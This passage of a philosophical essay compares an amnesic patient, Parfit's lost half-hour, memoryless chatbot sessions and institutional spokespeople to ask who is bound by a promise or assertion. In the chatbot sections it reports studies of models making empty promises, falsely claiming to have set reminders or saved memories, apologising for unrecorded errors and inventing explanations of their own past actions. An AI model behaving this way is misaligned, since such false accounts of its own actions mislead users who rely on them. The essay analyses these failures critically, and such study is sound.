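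In England and Wales, a person doesn't need a lasting memory to have the legal capacity to make a decision. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if he can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his choice. But retaining the information for only a short period doesn't by itself make him unable to decide. The information may be explained to him in simple language or with visual aids. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* contains the same rule about short retention. Under that Act, a person who lacks capacity for one decision may still have it for another, or for the same decision at another time.

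This approach suits KC well. After 15 seconds of silence, he could still tell Tulving what the question had been. If a researcher explained a memory test and he agreed to take it at once, he could plausibly remember the relevant facts long enough to weigh them.

Larger decisions are harder. In *Decision-Making Capacity, Informed Consent, and Surrogate and Substituted Judgment*, Haque and Bursztajn (2007) discuss treatment decisions for a patient with anterograde amnesia. They find "no easy answers" and doubt that the word "decision" comfortably applies. A person choosing between two serious treatments may need to compare them over several days and ask further questions, but a patient who forgets each conversation has to start again every time. When a person can't consent to research, the law in some places allows a representative to consent for them.

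Participants in a long study normally have the right to leave, but a person with profound amnesia can't decide to leave a study he has forgotten joining. Researchers can explain the study again at every visit and ask whether he wants to go on, and a carer can watch for signs that he is unhappy. A signed form can show that he agreed last time, but it shouldn't override his refusal if he now says no.

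Unlike a promise, consent doesn't commit the person who gives it to act later. When KC agreed to a memory test, he gave the researchers permission to run it, and they had to remember the appointment. If he had promised to phone a friend on Friday, he would have had to make the call himself. A decision can be legally valid even if the person retains the relevant information only briefly, but that doesn't show that KC could make a promise that takes days to carry out.

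Some promises hardly need memory. KC could have promised to hold a door open while someone carried in a box, and kept the promise before he forgot it. A promise to phone on Friday is more doubtful, because he would have had little chance of keeping it unaided. If he realised this, promising without saying so would have been misleading, much as it would be to promise someone the use of a car he might not be able to borrow.

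If a carer agreed to remind KC to phone his friend on Friday, he would be in much the same position as a busy manager who promises to call a client because she knows that her assistant keeps her diary. The friend would be relying on KC and the carer together, but KC would still be the one who owed the call. If the carer forgot, KC would have an excellent excuse for not phoning, and the friend could still ask him to phone on Saturday.

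### Remaining settled and reading a note

A reminder may not restore everything that KC loses when he forgets. In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, Grünbaum considers someone who stops assembling a wardrobe to have lunch, then carries on without asking again whether to build it. He argues that this requires the person to remain settled on finishing the wardrobe, not just to remember having worked on it or having planned to continue. He calls this state "commitment", but it is an intention and need not involve an obligation to anyone else.

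On his account, remembering an intention is different from remembering a fact about oneself. The intention stays inactive in long-term memory and becomes active again at the right moment. Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk (2021), in *A new cognitive model of long-term memory for intentions*, give the example of a person who promises in the morning to make a phone call and has to remember it in the afternoon. They model retrieval as a partly random race between her stored intentions.

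Grünbaum uses Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* to show what life would be like without this kind of memory. Its main character, Leonard Shelby, can't form new long-term memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. If he finds a note that reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether it records a current plan, one he has already carried out, or an order meant for someone else. Even if he works out what it means, he still has to decide whether to act on it.

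Grünbaum then imagines moving the notes inside Shelby's head, so that he remembers the words "kill him" without any external record. Shelby would still only be receiving a message from his past self and would have to think about what to do with it. Someone who reconsidered every plan this way would have very unstable plans. Grünbaum concludes that calendars and electronic reminders can't give stable intentions to someone who has no internal memory for intentions at all.

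The conference paper *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with a case of temptation. Someone has to do an unpleasant task before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, though waiting makes it more likely that something will go wrong. People can decide in advance to do such a task early in the week, and then do it. In some models, an agent makes a fresh choice at every point and memory only supplies information about the likely rewards. The paper argues that these models can't satisfactorily explain how people resist the temptation to delay. Intentions explain it better, because a person who keeps an intention doesn't reconsider the decision every morning.

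In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he learns and trusts his notebook without question. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was on that street even before he looked. Otto acts on his notes without having to puzzle over them as Shelby does. But his case doesn't show that a notebook can hold an intention, because the address is a fact and Otto already wants to go to the museum when he looks it up.

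Many of Shelby's difficulties come from bad notes. Suppose KC had written in his notebook, "On Monday I promised Ann I would phone her at six on Friday. Tick here when done." He would know who made the promise, what it was and whether he had kept it. If the page had no tick, he would still have to form the intention to phone, and Grünbaum is right that reading the note is not the same as having intended to phone all along.

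The note doesn't have to restore the obligation. If KC made a valid promise to Ann on Monday, he owes her the call on Friday even if the notebook is lost, just as Nadia still owed Tom a lift after she had forgotten about it. So the note gives KC a reason to decide again, but he has less to decide than he did on Monday. Someone who planned to stop at a bookshop can change his mind, but if Owens is right about promises, KC shouldn't even weigh the call against a television programme he would like to watch. He only has to check that the note is genuine and that Ann hasn't released him.

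A man who was inclined to keep any promise he learned he had made could therefore be fairly reliable, even though he formed the intention again each time. KC's steady character makes this easier to believe of him, but the tests of his choices and attitudes didn't measure whether he kept promises.

Such a man would depend heavily on the accuracy of his records. In *Memento*, Shelby deliberately writes himself a misleading clue, knowing he will soon forget why, and later kills a man because of it. KC would have been safer with a carer who had heard him make the promise, or with a phone call from Ann, since either could have told him if the page was wrong.

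## Is a chatbot session like a person with amnesia?

In some ways a chatbot without memory is very like KC. Within one conversation it gives sensible answers and can refer to something the user wrote ten minutes ago, because the software resends the transcript. It has plenty of general knowledge from its training, much as KC kept the facts he had learned before his accident. In both cases the knowledge is out of date. KC usually thought he was about ten years younger than he was, and a model that can't search the web has no information about events after its training data ends.

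A chatbot's manner also stays much the same from one session to the next, as KC's calm did. Developers aim for this, and some publish specifications of how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against these documents. Anthropic says it trains for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Under OpenAI's specification, refusals should be short and shouldn't mention that OpenAI trained the assistant. With each company's own model as judge, Anthropic's model complied in about 82 percent of the tests, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent, though all three models are now old. A specification can make sessions sound alike, but it doesn't record what the chatbot promised in earlier ones.

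The chatbot has no access to earlier sessions except through records that other people keep. The customer could paste Monday's transcript into Thursday's chat, just as a carer could have read the amnesia patient KC his diary.

Some users don't realise that they have to do this. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024, all with a free chatbot that had no memory between conversations. In 450 of these conversations, a user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. Nearly half of the 450 involved access to the internet, and only eight involved memory of an earlier conversation. One user wrote, "I forgot, what was the system message that I passed on to you earlier." Another explained that their laptop had died in the middle of a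 conversation about physics. The chatbot had no record of that conversation, but it asked whether they would like to continue it.

Probably more than eight people held this belief, because a user who thinks a chatbot remembers her reveals it only if she mentions an earlier conversation. These conversations also took place before memory features became common. People used to ChatGPT's memory may now be more likely to expect a retailer's chatbot to remember them.

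### One patient, many sessions

If KC had forgotten to phone Ann on Friday, she could have phoned him on Saturday. If he had borrowed money from her, she could have asked for it back, and if that failed, a court could have taken it from his bank account. She had these options because KC was one living man, whatever he remembered. The customer has none of them with Monday's session, because it stopped running when she closed the window and never owned anything.

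The same model may also have been answering hundreds of other customers on Monday while she was asking about her coat. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan on the idea that a chatbot's self is the underlying model. He notes that a model runs as "multiple, simultaneous instances", each of which is itself a candidate for selfhood.

A chatbot's consecutive sessions are no more closely connected than its simultaneous ones. Craver's case that the amnesic patient KC lasted as one person relied on causal links like the one between HM's practice at mirror drawing and his later skill. A chatbot's Monday session has no such effect on its Thursday session, and the two are alike only because they come from the same weights. Swapping their order would change neither session, whereas HM's drawing on the third day depended on his practice on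 the earlier days.

The developer might one day train a new model partly on Monday's transcript. Monday's session would then have a tiny and equal influence on every session of the new model.

### Parfit's lost half-hour

In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case that is closer to a chatbot session. He had taken sleeping pills that let a person stay awake for an hour but leave no memory of the second half. During that half-hour he could remember his past life as usual, but in the morning he would remember nothing he had thought or decided. If he solved a practical problem, intending to act on the solution wasn't enough, and he had to write himself a letter and leave it where he couldn't miss it. He once found such a letter under his razor and didn't remember writing it. In some respects, he says, "my relation to myself tomorrow is like a relation to another person."

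Parfit calls the lost half-hour a psychological branch line. The man awake at midnight and the man who wakes at seven both continue the life of the man who took the pill, but the man at seven doesn't continue the midnight man's thoughts. Chatbot sessions have the same structure, since each one starts from the trained model and none continues from where another stopped. KC's moods and habits, by contrast, could carry over from one day to the next.

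Suppose that in his lost half-hour Parfit had phoned a friend and promised to lend her his car. On the ordinary view he would have owed her the car in the morning, because he was the same man who had phoned, with the same body, past and car. The branch line had ended, but the main line of his life continued. Chatbot sessions are all branches with no main line, so when Monday's session ends, nobody wakes up to keep the promise it made.

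### What was the customer talking to?

The comparison has so far treated the session as the speaker, which is disputable. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, discusses four candidates for the speaker that the philosopher David Chalmers considers. The customer might have been talking to the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, or the thread, meaning the conversation as it builds up.

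Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The hardware is a poor candidate for what users talk to, because different machines may handle successive messages in one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays his comparison of these virtual entities to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. The shopper has a single cart, even though computers in several parts of the world implement it.

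If Chalmers is right, nobody in the story of the coat has amnesia, because the whole promise is still in Monday's thread and was never in Thursday's. If the retailer's website let the customer reopen Monday's chat, she could ask how the chatbot knew about the 90 days, and the chatbot could refer to that claim and defend or withdraw it. Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their other memories. Each morning the office self picks up where it left off, but the home self doesn't know what the office self agreed to.

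Congdon complains that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics and neglects what the interaction is like for the user. The customer probably thinks she is dealing with the shop's chatbot, which has the same name and manner every time she opens the window. If she is really talking to the model, then the same speaker gave both answers and the comparison with amnesia looks better. But this speaker would be holding hundreds of conversations at once without knowing in any of them what it was saying in the others. It could promise different things to two customers at the same moment, which KC never did because of his amnesia.

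### Having something to lose

Whichever candidate is right, it may be unable to commit itself to anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an AI system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix this, but Butlin and Viebahn think that such models still can't be sanctioned.

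Williams and Bayne (2024) explain this argument in *Chatting with Bots*. A speaker can be sanctioned only if other people keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to the fact that they do, and losing credibility would be bad for her. People can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and the chatbot may in a way be sensitive to their opinion, because human ratings shape a model's behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have any interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

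They defend the condition about interests with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, but it seems absurd to say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

The test is whether the speaker has something to lose. Marsili's prank caller passes because he has a reputation and a bank balance, even if nobody ever traces him. KC also passes, because he would be worse off if Ann stopped relying on him, whether or not he remembered why she no longer asked him for anything. The chatbot fails because, although the customer can complain to it as soon as she likes, it loses nothing when she does.

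A single session is an even worse candidate than the model. The customer will remember that the shop's chatbot is unreliable, and ratings may change the weights of a later model, but neither affects Monday's session, which is over. That session can't lose anyone's trust on Thursday, even if a future chatbot cared about its reputation.

Williams and Bayne agree that chatbots aren't fully able to assert, but they deny that a speaker must be either fully able to assert or unable to assert at all. They compare chatbots with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler only partly understands her words, has a limited grasp of other people's minds, and doesn't worry about her credibility. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, meaning that she has some of the features of a full asserter, or has them only to a limited degree. They think chatbots are proto-asserters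 too, with a different mixture of features.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots probably have states somewhat like beliefs, and part of their evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne also think in degrees about the argument from sanctions, and consider a system that meets two of the three conditions partway to being an asserter.

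The thermometer meets the same two conditions, which is a problem for this reply. Williams and Bayne can point out that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, defends its claims when a user challenges them, explains them, and takes them back if they prove unfounded.

Two other philosophers, Green and Michel, raise a more serious difficulty, at least for commitments. They doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, because promising and asserting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne answer that children gradually acquire the ability to promise and assert. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle what a speaker with half the ability owes. We don't usually hold toddlers to what they say, so the comparison with children doesn't help the customer who wants to know whether she can return her coat.

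On either view, little carries over from Monday's session to Thursday's. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the chatbot made no assertion of its own on Monday, though they allow that people can make assertions through an AI system. If Williams and Bayne are right, Monday's answer was a proto-assertion, but the behaviour that made it one took place within that conversation. The toddler is still the same child on Thursday, and her father can ask her again about the zoo. Thursday's session has the same tendency to defend and retract claims, but it doesn't contain the claim made on Monday.

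Unreliability does carry over between sessions. Both run on the same weights, so if Monday's session made up a return period, the customer has reason to doubt Thursday's answers too. She can doubt them without blaming Thursday's session for Monday's error, just as she would distrust a second copy of a misprinted timetable without blaming it for the first.

### Promises with nobody there to keep them

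A more practical question is whether anything could have carried out Monday's promise to flag the case. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if it is about something to be done after the reply that none of the chatbot's tools or software can do. They collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and "Have someone contact me about this charge." They tested four small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on these requests in five setups with different tools. A reply failed if it made an empty promise, claimed to have done something the chatbot hadn't done, or promised something possible without calling the tool that would do it.

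With no tools and no information about when they would run, the four models failed in 45.9 percent of replies. Most of the failures were empty promises, but in 8.7 percent of replies the model claimed that it had already set a reminder or done something similar. The failure rate varied with the tools available:

| Tools available | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
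| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory store | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a ticket system for human staff | 23.7% |

In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a short paragraph of facts to the model's instructions, beginning "You run only when the user sends a message." This cut the failure rate to 25.0 percent when the model had no tools. They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI. Without tools or the added facts, it failed in 4.4 percent of replies, and it usually told the user that it couldn't do what she asked.

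These figures need some caution, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and ran with different settings from the small models. When two people labelled a sample of the replies, they rejected about three in ten of the failures it had flagged. If all such replies count as successes, the small models' failure rate without tools is still at least 31.5 percent. The researchers also wrote more than half of the requests themselves. Without tools, the small models failed on 51.7 percent of these but on only 12.0 percent of the requests from a collection of customer-support messages. A retailer might therefore see a much lower failure rate than the main figure.

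If a chatbot without a scheduler promises to remind a user of something at nine the next morning, the promise is empty, because the chatbot won't be running at nine unless she happens to write to it then. Memory wouldn't help, because the model would have to be running to use it. This differs from any promise KC could have made. If he had promised to phone Ann on Friday, he would at least have been awake then, and somebody could have reminded him.

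Tang and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the chatbot's tools can tell that the promise is empty as soon as it appears. The user therefore has grounds for complaint before nine. Whoever set up the chatbot could have tested it for such promises beforehand. If KC had promised to phone without mentioning that he would probably forget, the user could have made a similar complaint, but with luck he might still have phoned.

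### Setting a reminder and writing a note

A scheduler runs at a set time, whereas a note in a notebook has no effect until someone reads it. The scheduler therefore supplies the timing that intentions have on Grünbaum's account and that Shelby's notes lack. At nine the software delivers the reminder or starts the model again, so no intention has to last overnight.

KC could have made a similar arrangement. Suppose he had promised Ann on Monday to pay her $50 on Friday and, while she was still in the room, had told his bank to make the transfer. He could then have forgotten the promise and still kept it, because he would have done his part on Monday.

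A memory store is closer to KC's notebook. A user can ask a chatbot to remember that she is allergic to shellfish, and the note will be useful when she next asks for a recipe. But she can't rely on a stored note for a reminder, because nothing reads it until she comes back.

Either arrangement works only if the model calls the tool. When the small models had a scheduler and made a promise that required it, they failed to call it 7.6 percent of the time. When they had a memory store, they falsely claimed to have saved something in 10.4 percent of their replies. Telling the models when they would run didn't make them use the scheduler more reliably. A stricter instruction never to promise anything they hadn't scheduled reduced failures but also led them to refuse more reminders they could have set. Tang and colleagues checked only that the model called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for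 nine in the evening would have counted as keeping a promise to remind someone at nine in the morning.

A scheduled action can also go ahead after the reason for it is gone. If Ann told KC on Wednesday to keep the money, his bank would still pay her unless he remembered the transfer, or someone told him about it, and he cancelled it. A user who tries to cancel a reminder in a new session has the same problem, unless that session can look up what an earlier one scheduled.

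None of this would have helped with the coat, because flagging a case requires a ticket that reaches the returns desk. After that, keeping the promise would have depended on the retailer's staff.

### Apologising for another session

When the customer complains on Thursday, the chatbot will very likely apologise. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz give an example from October 2024 in *Chatbot apologies*. A user began a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that a wrong answer from "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, though nothing in the conversation showed that there had ever been a wrong answer. Magnus and colleagues observe that chatbots tend to apologise because a user has expressed a grievance, whether or not it has any basis.

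Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full, or "categorical", apology, which has twelve typical features. Two are especially hard for a memoryless chatbot to provide. The person who apologises must be responsible for the wrong and must commit to doing better. Thursday's session may not be the speaker who was wrong on Monday, and any commitment it expresses disappears when the customer closes the window.

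Even with his memory loss, KC could have apologised properly if Ann had told him that he had forgotten to phone. He would have had to take her word for what happened, but he was the man who hadn't phoned, and he could have offered to put her name in his notebook at once. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot faces a more basic obstacle than memory loss, because it has no beliefs or intentions, and no attitudes about itself that "I am sorry" could express. Williams and Bayne would dispute the part about beliefs, but Magnus and colleagues argue that even if chatbots can assert things, an apology requires more than an assertion does.

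They also consider whether users might pretend that the apology is real. Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can be useful, because the user may still learn something about the world from its statements, such as a shop's opening hours. If she pretends that it apologises, she usually learns only about the pretence. They allow that a chatbot's apologies would at least carry information if it apologised only for real mistakes, and more profusely for worse ones.

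Chatbots also explain their mistakes, and these explanations can be misleading even within one session. For a master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied 24 conversations in which users followed up on a chatbot's errors over several messages. One user complained about a series of useless links to a laptop maker's website. The chatbot suggested that a link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Erdal calls this performative accountability. The user asks for an explanation, so the model produces text that reads like one, with no memory of why it generated the earlier reply.

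The customer would face the same difficulty if she pasted Monday's transcript into Thursday's chat. The chatbot could compare the 90 days with the policy page and tell her that the figure was wrong, but it could only guess where the figure had come from. Nadia's old message about parking might have reminded her of the sign she had read, but the transcript can't remind Thursday's session of anything, because that session didn't exist on Monday.

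A clerk at the returns desk wasn't there on Monday either, but if the retailer has authorised her, she can tell the customer that the shop made a mistake, apologise and take back the coat.

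## How does a spokesperson bind the institution?

The clerk can do this because the mistake was the shop's and she speaks for the shop. Companies, governments and universities rely on people like her, since individuals make most of their statements and promises for them. The clerk is a proxy, someone who speaks or acts on behalf of another, and the shop is her principal.

Suppose a water main bursts in June and part of a town has no water for two days. Ruth, the water company's press officer, reads reporters a statement that the burst has not contaminated the supply and that the company will refund a month's charges to every household that lost its water. By October she has forgotten the statement and moved to another job. Omar, who lost his water in June, asks her replacement, Daniel, for the refund. Almost everyone would agree that the company owes it to him. To see why Ruth's forgetting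 makes no difference, we need to know how her words bound the company.

### From one person's words to a company's commitment

In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig bases his answer on what philosophers call a status function, a role that a thing can perform only if people accept that it has that role. The rules of chess, for example, specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so two players have to agree on the objects before they can start. A bottle cap will do if both of them treat it as a rook. A $20 bill also has a status function, but a gun doesn't, because it fires whatever anyone thinks of it. Being a spokesperson depends on acceptance too, but the person who holds the role has to do something to fill it.

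The company gives Ruth the role, by whatever procedure it uses for appointments, and gives her a message. Reporters and residents must also understand the practice of speaking through press officers and know that Ruth is one. When she speaks in that role, her words count as the company's announcement. Ludwig compares this to a homeowner abroad who gives someone a power of attorney to sell his house. When she signs the papers, he has sold the house.

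The commitment therefore falls on the principal. An individual principal is committed just as if he had made the statement himself. Ludwig thinks a group's commitment is slightly different, because he doubts that a group could make the statement in its own voice. Its members commit themselves to treating the spokesperson's statement as settled when they act for the group. The water company has to set money aside for refunds, and its managers can't keep planning as if the supply might be contaminated. In *What are Group Speech Acts?* (2020), Ludwig uses the same idea to explain insincerity. Tobacco companies publicly denied that smoking causes cancer, while the people running them made decisions on the assumption that it does.

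On this account, the principal can be asleep, unconscious or even dead when the proxy speaks, because he made his contribution earlier, when he appointed her and told her what to say. The proxy's words are still her own rather than a recording of his, although the commitment is his. In 2017, for example, Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any official under me", people would have taken him to be talking about himself.

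### What the spokesperson answers for

When Ruth reads out a prepared text, she has to deliver it accurately and should believe that it is what the company wants to say. She doesn't have to believe the text itself or have evidence for it. In Ludwig's example, a spokesman for Richard Nixon denied that a certain decision had ever been put before the president. If Nixon knew this was false, Nixon was the one who lied, whatever his spokesman privately thought. The company is also responsible for answering challenges. If a reporter asks Ruth how the company knows that the water is clean, she can say that she will find out, but the company has to produce the test results or withdraw the claim.

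Most spokespeople also answer questions in their own words. The principal then has to explain its views to the spokesperson, who has to represent them faithfully. Her exact wording usually doesn't bind the principal, because she alone chose it. Ludwig discusses a 2015 interview in which Marie Harf of the US State Department was asked how better job opportunities could defeat the Islamic State. She began, "I think there's a few stages here," then described efforts to remove the group's leaders and fighters from the battlefield. A reporter could fairly write that the administration claimed to have a plan in several stages, but not that it claimed Harf thought there were several stages.

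Some of what a spokesperson says at a press conference isn't on the principal's behalf. If Ruth jokes with a reporter or calls on him by name, she speaks for herself and answers for it herself. If she says "I don't know", that doesn't mean the company has no policy. Some speakers exploit the difference. In 2017 an interviewer asked Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a spokeswoman for Donald Trump, whether Trump rejected Obama's denial. She replied that she personally wasn't "buying" it, and that she couldn't speak for the president on whether he believed the accusation. Viewers could take her doubts for the administration's position, and the administration could later say they were only hers.

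A spokesperson may also have the power to make policy. If the company had let Ruth decide on refunds, the figure she gave would have bound it even if nobody else there had thought of one. In *Proxy Agency* (2017), Ludwig compares this to a man who lets an agent manage his investments. The man buys and sells whatever shares the agent picks, though he never intended to buy those particular shares.

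### Does the company itself assert anything?

Lackey (2017) argues in *Group Assertion* that a group can assert something even when no individual does. On her view, the company asserted that the water was clean, even if Ruth wasn't asserting it in her own voice and the directors said nothing in public. She supports this by arguing that the rules for proper assertion apply to the group in such cases. If the water turns out to be contaminated, it is the company that made a claim it shouldn't have.

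She distinguishes two ways for a group to assert something. In the first, members coordinate their actions, as when tourists stranded on an island spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. In the second, which is far more common, the group asserts through a spokesperson who has the authority to speak for it.

Lackey disagrees with Ludwig about where this authority comes from. She imagines a police chief with the sole power to appoint a spokesperson, who chooses a woman, Jane, in a town where nearly everyone is sexist. The townspeople refuse to listen to Jane, and the other officers don't accept her either. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the department, so acceptance can't be what gives her the role. If it were, a statement Jane made today might not become the department's until years later, once the townspeople had changed their minds about women.

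Ludwig answers that a police department belongs to a much larger legal system, and that the people who sustain this system accept the chief's power to appoint a spokesperson. A hostile audience knows that Jane has the job but won't cooperate with her. He concedes that in a more extreme case, where everyone else in an isolated village, including the police chief, ignored the woman appointed under the rules and dealt with a man instead, the man would be the spokesperson.

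Lackey also mentions a recruit who joins the police only to undermine their sexist rules. She thinks he doesn't really accept those rules. Ludwig can reply that people may accept a role insincerely and still hold it, just as someone who signs a contract in bad faith is still party to it. But then acceptance requires fairly little, which was Lackey's complaint.

Lackey thinks the authority to speak for a group can arise in many ways. Members may vote for a spokesperson, or a monarch may inherit the right to speak for a nation. Authority can even arise because nobody objects. When a protester called Mary first tells journalists what the crowd outside the dean's office wants, she is giving her own opinion. If she does so day after day and none of the other protesters complains, at some point she starts to speak for them.

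The disagreement about whether the company "itself" asserts is narrow. Ludwig agrees that people should blame the company rather than Ruth if the statement is false. He denies only that the company is an agent in addition to its members, so he thinks "assert" has an extended sense here. Omar can claim his refund without settling whether groups have minds of their own.

He does need to know exactly what the company committed itself to, and Lackey's definition is too loose for this, as Marsili (2023) argues in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*. It requires a spokesperson to intend to convey information and to have the authority to convey it. But people also convey information by hinting. In one of Marsili's examples, a company knows that the batteries of its new e-cigarette can explode. It advertises only that the smoke is safe, which is true, hoping customers will conclude that the whole device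 is safe. On Lackey's definition, the company has asserted that the device is safe, and has therefore lied. Marsili thinks it has misled people without lying. In another example, a firm's label advises customers to use its conditioner with its shampoo, although the firm knows that the two work no better together. The label only gives advice, yet on Lackey's definition it makes an assertion.

Marsili extends his account of individual assertion to groups. A group asserts something through a spokesperson if she states it explicitly, presents it as true, and uses her authority to commit the group to it. The commitment again consists of accountability and discursive responsibility, both of which now fall on the group. The e-cigarette company has to defend its claim about the smoke. Customers can condemn the company for misleading them about the batteries, but it never took on a duty to defend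 the claim that the device was safe.

He also drops Lackey's idea that a spokesperson has authority over particular subjects, because authority can depend on almost anything. A lawyer may have authority to speak for a firm only at weekends, and a police officer may have authority only when in uniform.

Lackey and Marsili both accept that groups assert either jointly or through spokespeople. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects this division. He argues that it excludes some assertions by what he calls radically collaborative research groups, and wrongly includes groups speaking for one person. Three lawyers might write and sign a statement on behalf of a single client. They coordinate closely, but the assertion is the client's. On his account, speakers make a group assertion only if they exercise the authority to assert on behalf of a group, however many of them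 speak.

This account is simpler, and it explains why Ruth's remarks to her husband about the burst main commit only her. But it makes whether the institution is bound depend entirely on the speaker's authority, which outsiders often can't check.

### Four ways to bind a principal in law

Courts have to decide such cases even when the two sides disagree about what authority the speaker had. In 2006 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the American law on people who act for others. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. It describes four ways a principal can become answerable for a deal that someone else made in its name.

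Actual authority is authority that the principal has given. Suppose the water company asks Ruth to offer a café owner $500 for spoiled food in return for dropping the claim, and the owner accepts. The company owes the owner $500 because Ruth reasonably believed, from what the company had told her, that it wanted her to make this deal.

Apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably believe. Suppose the company privately tells Ruth not to go above $500, but has written to residents that she settles claims on its behalf. If she agrees to pay the café owner $700, and the owner has no reason to suspect a limit, the company owes the full amount. The owner's belief has to come from something the company said or did, so Ruth's own assurance that she had the power wouldn't be enough.

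Ratification is approval after the event. Suppose a repair engineer with no authority to settle claims tells a resident that he is acting for the company, and agrees that it will pay $200 for a ruined carpet. A manager who has that authority learns the terms and approves them. The company is then bound as if the engineer had had authority from the start. It wouldn't be bound if the manager had approved without knowing the important facts.

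Estoppel covers some cases in which the principal never presented the person as its agent. For example, a stranger might sit down at an empty desk in a company's office and take cash from a customer who has come to pay her bill. The company may have to bear her loss if it carelessly let her believe that he worked there, or if it knew about her mistake and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

These rules determine whose promise it was, but not whether a court will enforce it. Omar gave nothing in return for the refund, so in court he might have to show that he had relied on the promise.

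The rules also suggest that Lackey and Ludwig are each right about part of the problem. Jane's actual authority comes from her dealings with the police chief, so the town's prejudice can't remove it, but apparent authority exists only if the audience believes that the speaker has authority.

### The spokesperson who forgets and is replaced

The company had authorised Ruth when she read the statement in June. Her resignation ended her power to make new commitments for it but didn't undo the ones she had already made, just as dementia doesn't undo a contract a woman signed when she was well. Ruth has since forgotten, but that has no bearing on whether anyone owes the refund, because it was never hers to pay. There was at least a question whether forgetting could release Nadia from her promise to drive Tom to the airport, since that promise was her own.

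The company, however, has to last. If it had been a committee that the residents set up for the emergency and dissolved in August, Omar might find in October that nobody was left to pay him, unless another body had taken over its debts. Ludwig points out that many organisations outlast their founders because new people keep filling the same roles. He argues that newcomers can share in what an organisation's spokespeople do because, by joining, they accept how it works, including who may speak for it, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print. Ludwig is writing about existing spokespeople, but the point also applies to existing commitments. Daniel took a job at a company that already owed refunds, so he can't treat them as Ruth's private arrangement.

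Daniel can also defend or withdraw the June claim that the water was clean, if the company has given him that authority, although he never made the claim himself. He could look up the test results and repeat the claim, or announce that the company had been wrong. Ruth can no longer do either on the company's behalf. If Omar phones her at her new office and asks how she knew that the water was clean, she can only tell him what she remembers. Daniel couldn't cancel the refund in the same way, because only the households can release the company from its promise to them.

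Daniel needs a record to do any of this. Losing the record wouldn't end the company's obligation, just as losing his notebook wouldn't have released KC, the man with amnesia, from phoning his friend. But without a record, Daniel couldn't find out what the company owed, and Omar might not be able to prove it. A record outside the company, such as a reporter's recording, would work too. Losing its own copy would be a poor excuse for the company to pay late, since it can keep files and employ people to consult them.

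Suppose Daniel doesn't check, and tells a reporter in October that the company never pays refunds for burst mains. The company has then contradicted itself, because both spokespeople spoke on its behalf. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, argues that an honest statement by an organised group shouldn't conflict with what the group already knows unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. One of her examples is the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose new head announced in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. He spoke with the authority of his office, so the claim was the agency's, even though it contradicted years of reports by its own scientists. Hormio is concerned with distinguishing lies from honest mistakes. Daniel's mistake may be honest, but he can't defend it by saying that he wasn't the spokesperson in June. The company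 may change its policy for future bursts if it announces the change, but it still owes the June refunds.

Replacing a spokesperson doesn't always end her power at once, either. Under the *Restatement*, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If Ruth made another promise the day after she resigned, and the resident she made it to had dealt with her for months and had no reason to know she had left, the promise might still bind the company.

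### When the spokesperson goes too far

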